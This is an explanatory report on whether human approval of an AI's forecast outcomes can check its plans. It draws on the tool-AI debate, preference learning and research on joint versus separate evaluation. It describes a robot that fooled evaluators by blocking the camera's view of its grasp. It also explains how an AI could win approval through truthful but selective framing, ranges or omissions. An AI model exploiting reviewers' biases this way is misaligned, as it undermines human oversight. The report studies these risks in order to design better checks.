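# How Consistently People Judge Concrete Outcomes, and Whether Their Approval Can Check an AI's Plans

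## Why would anyone check an AI's plan by looking at its outcomes?

In plan approval, an AI shows a person, called the reviewer, its plan and its prediction of what the plan would bring about, and acts only if the reviewer accepts. The outcome presentation is whatever the reviewer looks at, such as a page of text, a table, a set of images or a simulation. Plan approval assumes that people can tell an acceptable outcome from an unacceptable one when they see it, even if they could not have said beforehand what would make it acceptable.

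Small versions already exist. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes a database agent that must display the full code of a query it has written and get a human's approval before it can save the query. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) lists helping people verify what an agent does among the problems that designers of such systems face. The proposals behind plan approval, however, were meant for much larger decisions than saving a query.

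A hospital might ask an AI for a plan to shorten waiting times in its emergency department. The AI proposes to move nurses there from the wards and to send patients with minor complaints to a clinic across town. It predicts that the average wait will fall from four hours to two and a half, that the change will cost £2 million a year, and that three more patients a year will die on the wards. Waiting time, cost and deaths are attributes of the outcome, the ways it can differ from other outcomes. The hospital's director reads the prediction and says yes or no.

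The director could instead try to write down in advance everything a good plan must respect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, explained why this is hard in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). He imagined a device called the Outcome Pump, which brings about any specified result by some physically possible route. The owner's mother is trapped in a burning building, so the owner specifies that she should get as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the sky. If the owner rules out explosions, the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Adding more exclusions does not solve the problem, because people never consider, and so never forbid, the plans they would find most terrible. Yet anyone who foresaw the explosion would reject it at once, without needing a rule about gas mains. Similarly, a hospital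 director would not think to write "do not shorten the queue by locking the doors at noon", but would turn down that plan without needing the rule.

### The tool AI exchange

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a design that makes the human responsible for looking ahead. He did so in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research organisation that hoped to choose a very powerful AI's goal well enough that the AI could safely act alone. Karnofsky thought such a project was more than 90% likely to end badly, even if a hundred of the world's best people checked the argument for it.

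*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, by Karnofsky, proposed "tool AI" as an alternative. He described an agent as a program that calculates which action would maximise some parameter, given the data it has, and then executes that action. A tool does the same calculation but only reports the action, the intermediate outcomes it would probably cause, and other actions that would also score highly. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another. Karnofsky believed that programmers could separate the calculation from the execution in nearly all existing software. He also argued that a program with no instruction to maximise anything in the world would have no reason to trick its user.

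Yudkowsky replied within a few months. He accepted that a planner that only reports might turn out to be the right design, but denied that it was an easy one. Karnofsky's sketch had four parts that nobody knew how to build: a grasp of what the user wants, a model of the world, a method of searching for plans, and a function that explains the chosen plan to the user. The last is harder than it sounds. The true explanation of why the chess computer Deep Blue moved a pawn is a tree of billions of possible continuations, so some process has to choose which part a human will see, and it needs a criterion for choosing. A system that chooses by how good the end result is may say something false that leads the user to a good result, and one that chooses by the user's happiness has a reason to recommend drugs.

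Stuart Armstrong made the same point more bluntly in *Tools versus agents* (2012). A tool asked to prevent human suffering might list two plans, to kill everybody and to cure all diseases, and people would pick the second. But a real plan would look more like a series of payments, emails and typed commands, and the reviewer would depend on the AI's summary to know what it would do. Armstrong therefore called the ability to summarise "nearly the entirety of the problem". People also could not choose a good way of summarising by inspecting sample summaries, because they would not know what was being summarised.

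Both objections are serious, but they concern what reaches the reviewer, and neither addresses whether a reviewer who received a faithful account would judge it well. Karnofsky's example doesn't address this either, because the driver in it just likes the route or doesn't.

### Safe plan identification

The reviewer's role became an explicit requirement a few years later, in pages that Yudkowsky and others wrote in 2015 and 2016 for Arbital, a website of technical explanations. The pages describe a "Task AGI", a general-purpose AI that carries out limited orders from people and does not pursue long-range aims of its own. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* lists the ability to question users before and during a task as an advantage of such a system. In the discussion under that page, Yudkowsky described a version that reports its plans and their probable consequences so that humans can check them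 before it proceeds.

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Safe plan identification and verification*, split the problem into three parts:

- the AI can identify outcomes in which the task really is fulfilled;
- it can generate an acceptable plan for reaching one of them without bad side effects;
- the user can verify, by asking further questions, that the plan is in fact acceptable.

In the hospital example, the first part excludes a plan that shortens only the recorded wait, say by starting the clock later. The second part covers the deaths on the wards. The third part requires the user, here the director, to know that the plan is safe, so no improvement in the AI's planning can satisfy it.

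People discussing this on Arbital also differed in how much they would rely on that third part. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who later worked at OpenAI, wanted humans to reject plans with huge side effects and the AI to learn from the rejections. Yudkowsky worried that a powerful search for plans that people approve would also find plans that they approve by mistake. The two disagreed about how learning systems behave, but the way reviewers err matters too. If they err rarely and at random, a search will find few mistakes to exploit, but if they err in regular ways, a planner that optimises for approval can exploit the pattern without anyone intending it.

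### The backflip

The strongest case for plan approval is that recognising an outcome is easier than specifying it. The best-known demonstration is an experiment in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) set out to train AI systems on tasks where people can "only *recognize* the desired behavior". In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher score. Somebody normally has to write the formula for that score, called the reward function, but the researchers let the program infer it from human judgements.

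One of the tasks was to make a simulated one-legged robot do a backflip. The robot began by moving at random. From time to time the system showed a person two clips of the robot, each one or two seconds long, and the person said which was better, that they were equally good, or that they could not be compared. The system fitted a reward function to the answers, trained the robot on it, and showed the person new pairs, favouring those on which its predictions disagreed most. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, the robot could flip, land upright and do it again. The researchers also wrote a reward function by hand, which took two hours and produced a less elegant flip, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017).

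The method has since become a standard part of training language models. What makes the original useful here is how openly it states its assumptions about the judge. Call the total reward that the fitted formula gives to the first clip R₁, and to the second R₂. The model then puts the probability that the person prefers the first clip at

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Equal totals give 50%, and a lead of two units gives about 88%. Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps the probability at 95% however large the lead. This describes someone who judges by a single stable scale and occasionally makes random mistakes. Across 900 comparisons, such mistakes largely cancel out, but an error that goes in the same direction every time does not, and the system will learn it as though it were part of what the person wanted. The hospital's director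 gives only one answer, so even random mistakes cannot average out.

The backflip is good but narrow evidence about human judgement. The researchers gave the feedback themselves, and they knew what they were looking for. On other tasks they hired contractors. In simulated robotics, the contractors' answers were between half as efficient and just as efficient as those of an error-free artificial judge, and in one case did better. In the Atari game Qbert, the program trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. A backflip is also over in a second or so, with everything that matters on the screen, while the effects of a hospital plan last for years and fall mostly on people the director will never meet.

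OpenAI also reported a failure in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera. It only appeared to be grasping the object, and the evaluators rewarded it. The video was accurate, but people had trouble judging depth in it. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines as depth cues, so in this case presenting the outcome better corrected people's judgement.

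### What the check asks of people

A reviewer's approval is informative about a plan only if it depends on the outcome and not on incidental details of how someone presented the outcome or asked about it. Psychologists and economists have names for two versions of this requirement.

Description invariance is the requirement that people give the same verdict on an outcome when it is described in equivalent ways. Suppose the hospital's wards treat 3,000 patients a year. Then "three more deaths a year" and "a fall in the survival rate from 99.0% to 98.9%" describe the same outcome. If a director would reject the plan after reading the first description but accept it after reading the second, whoever writes the summary can determine the decision by choosing which description to use.

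Procedure invariance requires that equivalent ways of asking produce the same preference order. If the director chooses the nurse plan over a plan to build extra treatment rooms, the director should also give the nurse plan a higher score when rating each plan out of ten.

The director could come to regret a verdict that passed both tests. Plan approval therefore also depends on people still endorsing their verdict once they live with the outcome. That takes some ability to foresee, from a page of figures, what a year on the depleted wards will be like for the staff.

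How strictly a reviewer must meet these demands depends on whether the job is to rank plans or to veto them. Ranking means putting several plans in order to find the best, as Karnofsky's driver does with routes. A veto is a yes-or-no check meant to stop bad plans. Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* gives the example of an AI that has no understanding of human intentions and is told to cure cancer. It might propose plans that remove the tumour and kill the patient, and the user would have to veto them. A reviewer who only vetoes plans can be fairly inconsistent without causing harm. If the director prefers the nurse plan on Monday and the treatment rooms on Tuesday, either choice is safe so long as both plans are tolerable.

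In other ways a veto is harder. The reviewer may have to decide whether a single plan is good enough, with no other plan to compare it to. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons over absolute scores because people gave them more consistently. Bad plans may also become rare. Arbital warns of a "Valley of Dangerous Complacency", in which the AI is nearly always right but occasionally very wrong, and the user has stopped looking closely. We can partly calculate how many missed bad plans are acceptable.

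If the AI could be wrong or dishonest, a bad approval might be its fault. This report therefore assumes that the AI forecasts accurately and leaves out nothing the director asks about, so that any remaining failure is one of human judgement. If it predicts a wait of two and a half hours and three more deaths, that is what will happen. This assumption is generous, and it sets aside much of what Yudkowsky and Armstrong feared in 2012.

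Even when a forecast is accurate, the AI still chooses how to present it to the reviewer. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 15*, a set of reading notes on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, considered an AI that previews its actions before taking them. Grace pointed out that the future is large compared with a human brain or a short conversation, so the AI would have to summarise heavily. It could draw attention to a subtle fault only if it already suspected that people would mind. The hospital's forecast is far smaller, but it too has to fit on a page. The AI can truthfully show the director a wait of two and a half hours alone, beside the current four-hour wait, or beside the ninety minutes that a more expensive plan would achieve.

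## Does an outcome look the same alone as it does beside an alternative?

Psychologists call it separate evaluation when people judge one option on its own, and joint evaluation when they judge two or more side by side. The simplest form of plan approval is separate evaluation, because the director sees only one plan.

People can prefer one outcome when they compare two side by side and the other when they judge each alone. In 1992 Max Bazerman and colleagues gave people a story about two neighbours who had to divide the money from a vacant lot between their houses. Participants took the side of one neighbour and judged possible settlements. One settlement gave them $600 and the other neighbour $800, and another gave each of them $500. When participants saw these two together, 75% found the unequal settlement more acceptable. When they rated settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal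 one higher. A change in preference that comes only from how people are asked is called a preference reversal. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues reviewed this result and many like it in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (1999).

Few real decisions are purely a matter of judging an option alone or beside an alternative. A house buyer may see ten houses in a week, reject them all, and then decide on each new one as it comes up while remembering the ten. A director who has read many plans can likewise compare a new one with those they remember. But Hsee and colleagues also cite evidence that people who are not shown an alternative do not usually think of one.

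### The evaluability hypothesis

*The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) explains these reversals by differences in evaluability, which is how easily a person can tell whether a given value of an attribute is good or bad without a comparison. A person can understand a value and still be unable to judge it. A traveller in an unfamiliar country knows what $50 is but may have no idea whether it is a good price for a hotel room. Likewise, the director knows how long two and a half hours is but may not know whether it is a good average for a department of that size.

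Evaluability depends on what a person knows about the other values an attribute could take. Hsee and colleagues describe this with an evaluation function, which maps each value to the impression it makes when people see it alone. Suppose everybody knows that higher values are better.

- People who know nothing else cannot place any value, so all values seem about equally middling and the function is a flat line.
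- People who also know the neutral point, such as the average, can tell good from bad but not good from very good. The function is close to a step, low on one side of the average and high on the other.
- People who know the worst and best possible values can place everything in between. The function is a slope, and the narrower the range, the steeper it is.

Real people guess at what they lack, so the flat line tilts a little and the step has rounded corners. The researchers tested the three shapes on 294 college students, who played the part of admissions officers. Each student rated one foreign applicant, Jane, from 0 (extremely poor) to 10 (extremely good), on the basis of her score in an exam that the students had never heard of. The researchers varied Jane's score and what they told the students about other people's scores. The average ratings were:

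| What the students knew | Jane scored 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average was 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The worst was 1,100 and the best 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Students who knew nothing about the exam rated a score of 1,400 only 0.7 points above a score of 1,100, a difference that chance could explain. Students who knew the range rated the same two scores more than five points apart. Those who knew only the average rated 1,300 and 1,400 almost the same, but both well above 1,200.

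A reviewer who can tell only whether an outcome is better or worse than some neutral point can still veto bad plans, if that point happens to be the line between acceptable and unacceptable plans. A director who knows only that the national average wait is four hours will tend to see any shorter wait as good, though four hours may be a terrible standard.

Reversals arise because most plans differ on more than one attribute. Suppose one attribute is hard to evaluate and another is easy. A person who sees a single option gives the hard attribute a middling score whatever its value, so their judgment depends on the easy one. A person who sees two options can compare them, so the hard attribute starts to affect their judgment. The easy attribute gains little influence, because its value was already clear. If the hard attribute matters enough to the person, their preference flips. The hypothesis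 therefore also predicts the direction of the flip. The option that is better on the hard attribute should do better side by side than alone.

### Switching the reversal on and off

Hsee checked that prediction with 112 students who imagined hiring a programmer to work in a computer language called KY, for a salary between $20,000 and $40,000. One candidate had written 70 KY programs in the last two years and had a college grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Students who saw both candidates offered the experienced one $33,200 and the one with better grades $31,200. Students who saw only one candidate offered $26,800 to the experienced one or $32,700 to the one with better grades. Hsee also asked these students to rate, from 1 to 4, whether they had any idea how good each figure was. The ratings were 3.7 for the grade average and 2.1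 for the number of KY programs.

This fits the hypothesis, but people might give experience more weight in a comparison for some other reason. A better test keeps the options the same and changes only how easily people can evaluate them. Hsee tested both making them easier to evaluate and making them harder.

In one experiment, 98 students priced two televisions. One was rated 90 for picture clarity and 9 for warranty, and the other 40 and 18. When the students knew only that higher numbers were better, they priced the set with the clearer picture higher, both alone and side by side. Hsee then told them that the warranty rating was the length of the warranty in months. Side by side, the clearer set still got the higher price, but among students who saw only one set, the one with the longer warranty now did. An accurate explanation of one attribute had made the preference depend on whether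 the sets were seen together. An AI could cause the same kind of reversal in a hospital director's judgments, without misstating anything, by carefully explaining a plan's cost and leaving a measure of patient safety as a bare number.

The other experiment removed a reversal. Here 202 students priced CD changers, machines that hold several discs. Changer J held 5 discs and had a distortion figure of 0.003%, while changer S held 20 discs and had a figure of 0.01%. All the students learned that lower distortion meant better sound. Half of them also learned that most changers on the market ranged from 0.002% (best) to 0.012% (worst). These are the average prices they were willing to pay:

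| | Changer J (better sound) | Changer S (more discs) |
|---|---|---|
| No range, side by side | $228 | $204 |
| No range, alone | $212 | $256 |
| Range given, side by side | $222 | $186 |
| Range given, alone | $222 | $177 |

When given one sentence about the range, people who saw only one changer priced it much as if they had seen both. This is encouraging for plan approval, because an AI with only one plan to offer could still supply such a sentence.

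Students who price imaginary electronics have little at stake, and the experiments do not show how a director would behave after a week with the documents. But the same pattern appeared in a 1993 study by Lowenthal, described by Hsee and colleagues, in which people judged two candidates for Congress. One would create 5,000 jobs and had a conviction for a minor offence, and the other would create 1,000 jobs and had a clean record. People voted for the first when they saw both, but rated the second more favourably when they saw each separately. The jobs figures were forecasts of outcomes, as an AI's would be, and few voters know whether 1,000 jobs is a lot.

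### Two plans for the hospital

The mechanism is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose plan J would cut the average wait in the emergency department by 40 minutes, but patients would have to fill in the same form twice. Plan S would cut the wait by 20 minutes and has no such flaw. A simple model of the director's judgement is

V = w₁·f₁(x) + w₂·f₂(y).

Here x is the number of minutes saved and y is whether the plan has the flaw. The functions f₁ and f₂ turn these into scores between 0 and 1, and the weights w₁ and w₂ are how much the director cares about each. All the numbers here are invented. The weights are 0.7 for time and 0.3 for the flaw. Filling in a form twice is annoying with or without another plan to compare, so the flaw scores are 0.3 for J and 0.7 for S in both cases. Minutes saved are harder to judge alone, so 40 minutes scores 0.55 and 20 minutes scores 0.50. Side by side,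 the director can see that 40 minutes is twice as much as 20, and the scores spread out to 0.90 and 0.40.

| | Plan J | Plan S |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.475 | 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56 |
| Side by side | 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72 | 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.49 |

S scores higher when the outcomes are judged alone, and J scores higher when they are judged side by side, although the forecast and the director's weights are the same in both cases. The flaw puts J 0.12 points behind S, so J needs a lead of about 0.17 in its time score to catch up (0.12 divided by 0.7). Its lead is 0.05 when the outcomes are judged alone and 0.50 when they are judged side by side.

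A veto has the same problem. If the director approves any plan that scores at least 0.50, J fails and S passes when the director sees them separately, but J passes and S just fails when they appear together. Here, a wrong rejection means patients wait somewhat longer. The problem is more worrying when the hard-to-evaluate attribute is a harm. Suppose a plan shortens the queue but adds 0.8 infections per 1,000 days that patients spend in a bed. A director who cannot tell whether 0.8 is a lot will score it near the middle, and the shorter queue may be enough to get the plan approved.

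### When less looks better

In all these examples, each option has some merit, so both verdicts could be defended. *Less Is Better* (Hsee, 1998) used pairs in which one option was simply better, so a verdict favouring the other would be wrong.

In one experiment, 104 students priced dinnerware in a clearance sale. The smaller set had 24 pieces, all intact. The larger set had the same 24 pieces plus 8 cups, 2 of them broken, and 8 saucers, 7 of them broken, so it had 31 intact pieces. Students who saw only one set would pay $32.69 for the smaller and $23.25 for the larger. Those who saw both would pay $29.70 for the smaller and $32.03 for the larger. In a second experiment, 69 students priced ice cream from a drawing that gave the amounts. Students who saw only one serving would pay $2.26 for seven ounces heaped above the rim of a small cup and $1.66 for eight ounces in a partly filled large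 cup. Those who saw both would pay $1.56 for the seven ounces and $1.85 for the eight. A third experiment, with 83 students and no side-by-side version, asked how generous a friend was who had given either a $45 scarf, from a shop where scarves cost $5 to $50, or a $55 coat, from a shop where coats cost $50 to $500. The giver of the scarf seemed more generous.

Hsee argues that people found it hard to evaluate the amount they should care about, but easy to compare it with a nearby reference. Few people know what eight ounces of ice cream is worth, but anyone can see that a cup is not full. Similarly, a hospital plan that promises 40 new beds and delivers 31 would look like a failure, even though it delivers more beds than a plan that promises 24 and delivers 24.

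As Hsee points out, nobody in these experiments knowingly preferred less. Only the experimenter could see both options. An AI seeking approval for a plan is in the experimenter's position, since it has usually considered many plans before it shows the director one.

Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, repeated the three experiments with 403 people, having registered their methods in advance. They measured each effect as d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the answers, for which 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large. The preference for less in separate evaluation held up every time:

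| | Original d | Replication d |
|---|---|---|
| Scarf and coat | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Ice cream | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| Dinnerware | 0.97 | 0.76 |

The preference for more in joint evaluation replicated less well, though it had seemed too obvious to doubt. The effect fell from 0.92 to 0.33 for the ice cream and from 0.37 to 0.09 for the dinnerware, where the replication could not rule out zero. These drops are approximate because the replication used a slightly different formula. SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a conference talk on the replication, raised the possibility that the proposed mechanism is wrong.

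The low price people offered for the larger dinnerware set may partly reflect a real preference, since some buyers may not want a box with nine broken pieces even when they can count the intact ones. This explanation doesn't apply to the ice cream, where people still preferred the larger serving when they saw the two side by side. We can safely conclude that people rate a good option lower when it looks incomplete, but we can be less sure that showing them a second option beside it will correct this.

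Expertise seems to help only partly. Hsee expected people in the ice cream business not to overvalue the overfilled cup, because they know what an ounce is worth. But Conversable Economist's *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018), which summarizes work by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, reports that experienced baseball card traders who saw only one package also valued ten good cards above ten good cards with three poorer ones added. Their reversal was weaker than that of novices.

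### Birds, pandas and deaths on the wards

The most important attribute of a large plan is often the number of lives at stake, which people find very hard to evaluate. In a 1992 study, Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups how much they would pay to save migrating birds from dying in uncovered oil ponds. The groups were told that 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year were at stake. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so the value per bird fell about ninetyfold from the smallest number to the largest. Hsee and colleagues again explain this by a flat evaluation function. People who have no idea how many birds die in ponds, they argue, react to the fact that birds are dying and not to the number.

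Economists who use surveys of this kind to value public goods reply that many such surveys pass a scope test, in which separate groups price different amounts of the same good and the larger amount gets the higher price. A good survey can therefore reduce people's insensitivity to scale. But a survey passes the test if the price goes up, even if the increase is unreasonably small. A director could pass it and still find 300 deaths only slightly worse than 30.

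Comparison also helps people take quantity into account. In a 1998 study by Frederick and Fischhoff, the values people gave depended much more on the amount of a good when each person valued several amounts than when each valued only one.

Judgments also depend on whether people value something by feeling or by calculation, a distinction Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004) drew in *Music, pandas, and muggers*. When people saw photographs of pandas, they did not give significantly more to save four than to save one. Hsee and Rottenstreich concluded that people who rely on feeling respond to the difference between nothing and something but hardly to further increases, while people who calculate respond more evenly. The evidence for this is weaker than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Music, Pandas, and Muggers*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists only one attempt, from 2021, with a mixed outcome.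 The 2021 study repeated an experiment that compared music books with cash and found an effect in the same direction but about half the size.

If the distinction holds, it affects how an AI should present a plan. Photographs or a vivid simulation may make the three extra deaths on the wards feel real to the director, who might otherwise skim past them, but may also make three deaths and thirty feel alike. A director who reacts that way would reject a good plan over a small harm and be no more alarmed by a much larger one.

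People who see an outcome alone also look for something to compare it with, and may choose the wrong thing. Hsee and colleagues describe two conservation programmes. One would save 20% of the 50,000 endangered birds in a forest, and the other 80% of the 5,000 in a smaller forest. The first saves 10,000 birds and the second 4,000, but they expected people to rate the second higher when judging each programme alone, because 80% sounds like a lot. They had not tested this exact comparison, but relied on similar studies, including one by Baron in 1997, which found that people paid more attention to proportions when different people judged each option than when the same people judged both.

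People who judge a problem on its own tend to compare it with other problems of its kind. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade asked about multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, among the elderly, and about cyanide fishing on coral reefs in Asia. People judged the disease more important when they saw the two problems together, but the fishing more important when they saw each alone. This was apparently because cyanide fishing is serious compared with other ecological problems, while myeloma is minor compared with other threats to human health. A hospital director who approves plans for the wards, the car park and carbon emissions one at a time could likewise compare each plan only with similar ones, and never compare the three with each other.

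Small (2010) found a similar effect in sympathy for victims. Across several studies, people sympathised more with victims who had lost something than with victims who had never had it, but this difference disappeared when they compared the victims directly. When people judge each plan separately, closing a clinic might therefore look worse than leaving an equally needy district without one.

### General evaluability theory

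General evaluability theory, a later extension of the hypothesis, uses three factors to predict when people will respond to different values of an attribute they care about. Mode is whether people judge options jointly or separately. Knowledge is what they know about the attribute's range, average and spread. Nature is whether people have a built-in scale for it. People can tell that a room at 5°C is too cold without a comparison or a statistic, but the size of a diamond means little to someone who has never shopped for one. According to the theory, any one of the three factors can make people sensitive to an attribute when the other two do not.

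Nature is the factor least likely to help someone reviewing a plan. A patient with a broken wrist can feel the difference between one hour and four, but the director only reads the two numbers, along with a cost in millions and a count of deaths, and has no built-in scale for judging any of them. The system's designers can supply the other two factors, knowledge and comparison. *When Is More Better?*, a short paper on the same theme, adds the panda result and lists reliance on feeling, poor evaluability and separate evaluation as three causes of insensitivity to magnitude. A well-designed presentation of outcomes could address all three.

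### Other explanations

At least two rival accounts suggest that low evaluability is not the only cause of these reversals. If it were, a sentence telling people the range of possible values would eliminate nearly all of them.

One explanation, which Bazerman and colleagues proposed in 1998, is that people give more weight to what they think they should care about when they judge options together, and to what they want when they judge an option alone. On this view, people in the neighbour study wanted not to get less than the neighbour, but could not justify giving up $100 to avoid it once they saw both settlements. Hsee and colleagues accept this as a possible explanation of that study, but object that it is often impossible to say in advance which attribute people will think they should care about. They add that this explanation cannot account for why information about distortion made the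 CD changer reversal disappear.

*Beyond preference reversal* (Li and Hsee, 2019) later incorporated both ideas. Earlier experiments had varied two attributes at once, so nobody could tell whether one gained influence in joint evaluation or the other lost it. Li and Hsee ran four experiments that varied one attribute at a time, and the results supported two claims. The first is that an attribute people find justifiable but hard to evaluate, such as whether a programmer has written 100 or 200 programs, matters more when they compare options side by side. The second is that an attribute that is easy to evaluate but hard to justify, such as whether the programmer belongs to a minority that suffers discrimination, matters more when people judge an option alone. Range information would not reduce this second kind of influence, because people can already evaluate the attribute. A director who dislikes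 a plan because it benefits an unpopular group of patients needs a comparison that makes that reason hard to defend.

In the other account, proposed by Weaver and Garcia (2018) in *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, people average the parts of a package when they see it alone and add them up when they see it beside another. Suppose a plan's main benefit is worth 9 points and a minor one 5. Including the minor benefit would lower the plan's score from 9 to 7 if people average, and raise it to 14 if they add. In one of the paper's four studies, law professors judged candidates for a faculty post. Adding articles in middling journals to an article in a better one lowered a candidate's rating when the professors saw that candidate alone, but raised it when they saw the same candidate beside a rival.

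Averaging explains the dinnerware and baseball card results at least as well as evaluability does, but the two explanations imply different remedies. Law professors already know how good a middling journal is, so telling them the range of journal quality would probably change nothing. The explanations do overlap somewhat, because Weaver and Garcia traced their effect to a shift in people's reference points. If averaging is common, an AI is more likely to get a plan approved if it leaves out the smaller benefits. Its summary would be less complete, though everything in it would still be true.

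### Is it safer to show the reviewer two plans?

The obvious way to avoid separate evaluation is to always give the director an alternative. Hsee and colleagues think joint evaluation is better in most cases because it makes trade-offs explicit. They cite a study by Frisch and Jones in which people described one of their own decisions that had turned out very well and one that had turned out very badly. The biggest difference in how they had made the two decisions was whether they had considered alternatives. They already knew the results, though, and may have remembered their successful decisions as more carefully considered than they were.

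Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, argues that neither mode is reliable. In separate evaluation, people may neglect something important because they cannot evaluate it, while in joint evaluation they may give too much weight to an unimportant difference because it is easy to see. With the CD changers, 0.003% distortion looks better than 0.01% side by side, but most listeners may be unable to hear the difference, and they will notice having 15 fewer discs whenever they want different music. Hsee and colleagues make the same point about loudspeakers. A buyer who compares two models in the shop chooses the ugly one because it sounds slightly better, but at home the buyer has nothing to compare the sound with and still has to look at the ugly speakers. Psychologists call this distinction bias, the overweighting of differences that will not matter later.

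The argument is weaker for the hospital than for loudspeakers, because Hsee and colleagues limit it to decisions whose main purpose is a good experience for the person who lives with the result. If plan J saves 20 minutes more than plan S, patients get those minutes whether or not they know about plan S. Avoiding an infection is likewise worth the same to a patient who does not know that another plan would have caused it. Where an outcome matters for its own sake, the case for comparing options is stronger than the case against it. Sunstein concludes that joint evaluation is often better in law and policy, and that the right choice between joint and separate evaluation depends on the goal, such as consumer welfare or the prevention of discrimination.

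Comparison can also make bad options look better than they would alone, and this weakness matters more to someone with a veto. Hsee and Leclerc ran six experiments on how seeing two options together changes the attractiveness of both. Chicago Booth's *Weighing the Options* reports that products that people consider better than average look less attractive in joint evaluation. Hsee and colleagues note in their review that poor products look better together than alone. If the same is true of plans, two bad plans seen together would each look more acceptable than either would alone. The director would probably pick the less bad one, but might approve it when both should be rejected.

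Whoever chooses the alternative also gains power over the judgment. Sunstein describes how a seller can exploit both separate and joint evaluation. With a single product, the seller displays good attributes that buyers can evaluate and states the bad ones in units that they can't. With two products, the seller sets up an easy comparison on something that looks important, whether or not it makes any difference to the buyer's life. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017) reports two studies in which adding a third option changed the reversal. Sunstein would prefer what he calls global evaluation, but concedes that it is often not feasible. An AI could perhaps list far more of the options than a seller would, but the director would still have to read them.

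Range information avoids some of these problems because it helps the director judge a single plan without a worse plan beside it to make it look good. But Beattie and Baron found in 1991 that range information changed judgements only of unfamiliar things. It did not remove a separate kind of reversal, between choosing and rating, for microwave ovens whose prices people already understood. Someone also has to supply the range, and its width affects the verdict.

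Suppose the director now sees plans J and S separately, each with a range for the minutes saved, and scores the time in proportion to where it falls in that range. The weights and flaw scores stay the same. If the range runs from 0 to 50 minutes, because the best comparable hospital saved 50, then J's 40 minutes score 0.80 and S's 20 minutes score 0.40. J wins overall, 0.65 to 0.49. If the range runs from 0 to 240 minutes, because abolishing the four-hour wait is the best result imaginable, the time scores fall to 0.17 and 0.08, and S wins, 0.27 to 0.21. With these weights, S overtakes J once the range is wider than about 117 minutes. Both ranges are accurate, so an AI that answers every question honestly could supply either one. The director should therefore decide which hospitals or plans to use for comparison before seeing how the proposed plan compares with them.

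## Do choosing, rating and rejecting give the same answer?

An AI can ask the director to judge the same plans, with the same ranges, in several ways. The director could choose between two plans, score each out of ten, name the most the hospital should pay for each, or reject the worse one. These methods often rank the same options differently, which violates procedure invariance. Psychologists first showed this with gambles, because an experimenter can state a gamble's outcomes and probabilities exactly.

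### The likely bet and the long shot

One bet offers a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. Another offers a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs are almost identical:

- likely bet: 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95
- long shot: 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave this pair and others like it to 173 male undergraduates. The students first chose the bet in each pair that they would rather play. About an hour later, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. They chose the likely bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they then put a higher price on the long shot. When they chose the long shot, they put a higher price on the likely bet only 6% of the time.

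Careless answers would not produce such a lopsided pattern, and Lichtenstein and Slovic could not fit the data with a model in which each person had a single preference and sometimes misreported it. The students also were not indifferent between the bets. On a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), they rated the strength of their preference for the likely bet at 3.10 when they later reversed it and 3.06 when they did not.

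The proposed explanation is that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, but not far enough. Suppose someone makes 70% of the adjustment needed to reach the average payoff. The likely bet starts at $4 and needs to fall by only 5 cents, so its price is about $3.97. The long shot starts at $16 and needs to fall by $12.06, but falls by only $8.44, to $7.56. The 70% is invented, but the errors it produces resemble the real ones. The students priced long shots $3.56 above their average payoff and likely bets 7 cents below it. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, because they can compare the chances and the prizes directly.

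A second experiment asked people how much they would pay for each bet. It produced fewer reversals but helped show what causes them. Across 49 pairs of bets, the relative size of the prizes affected only the prices people gave, and the difference in possible losses affected only their choices.

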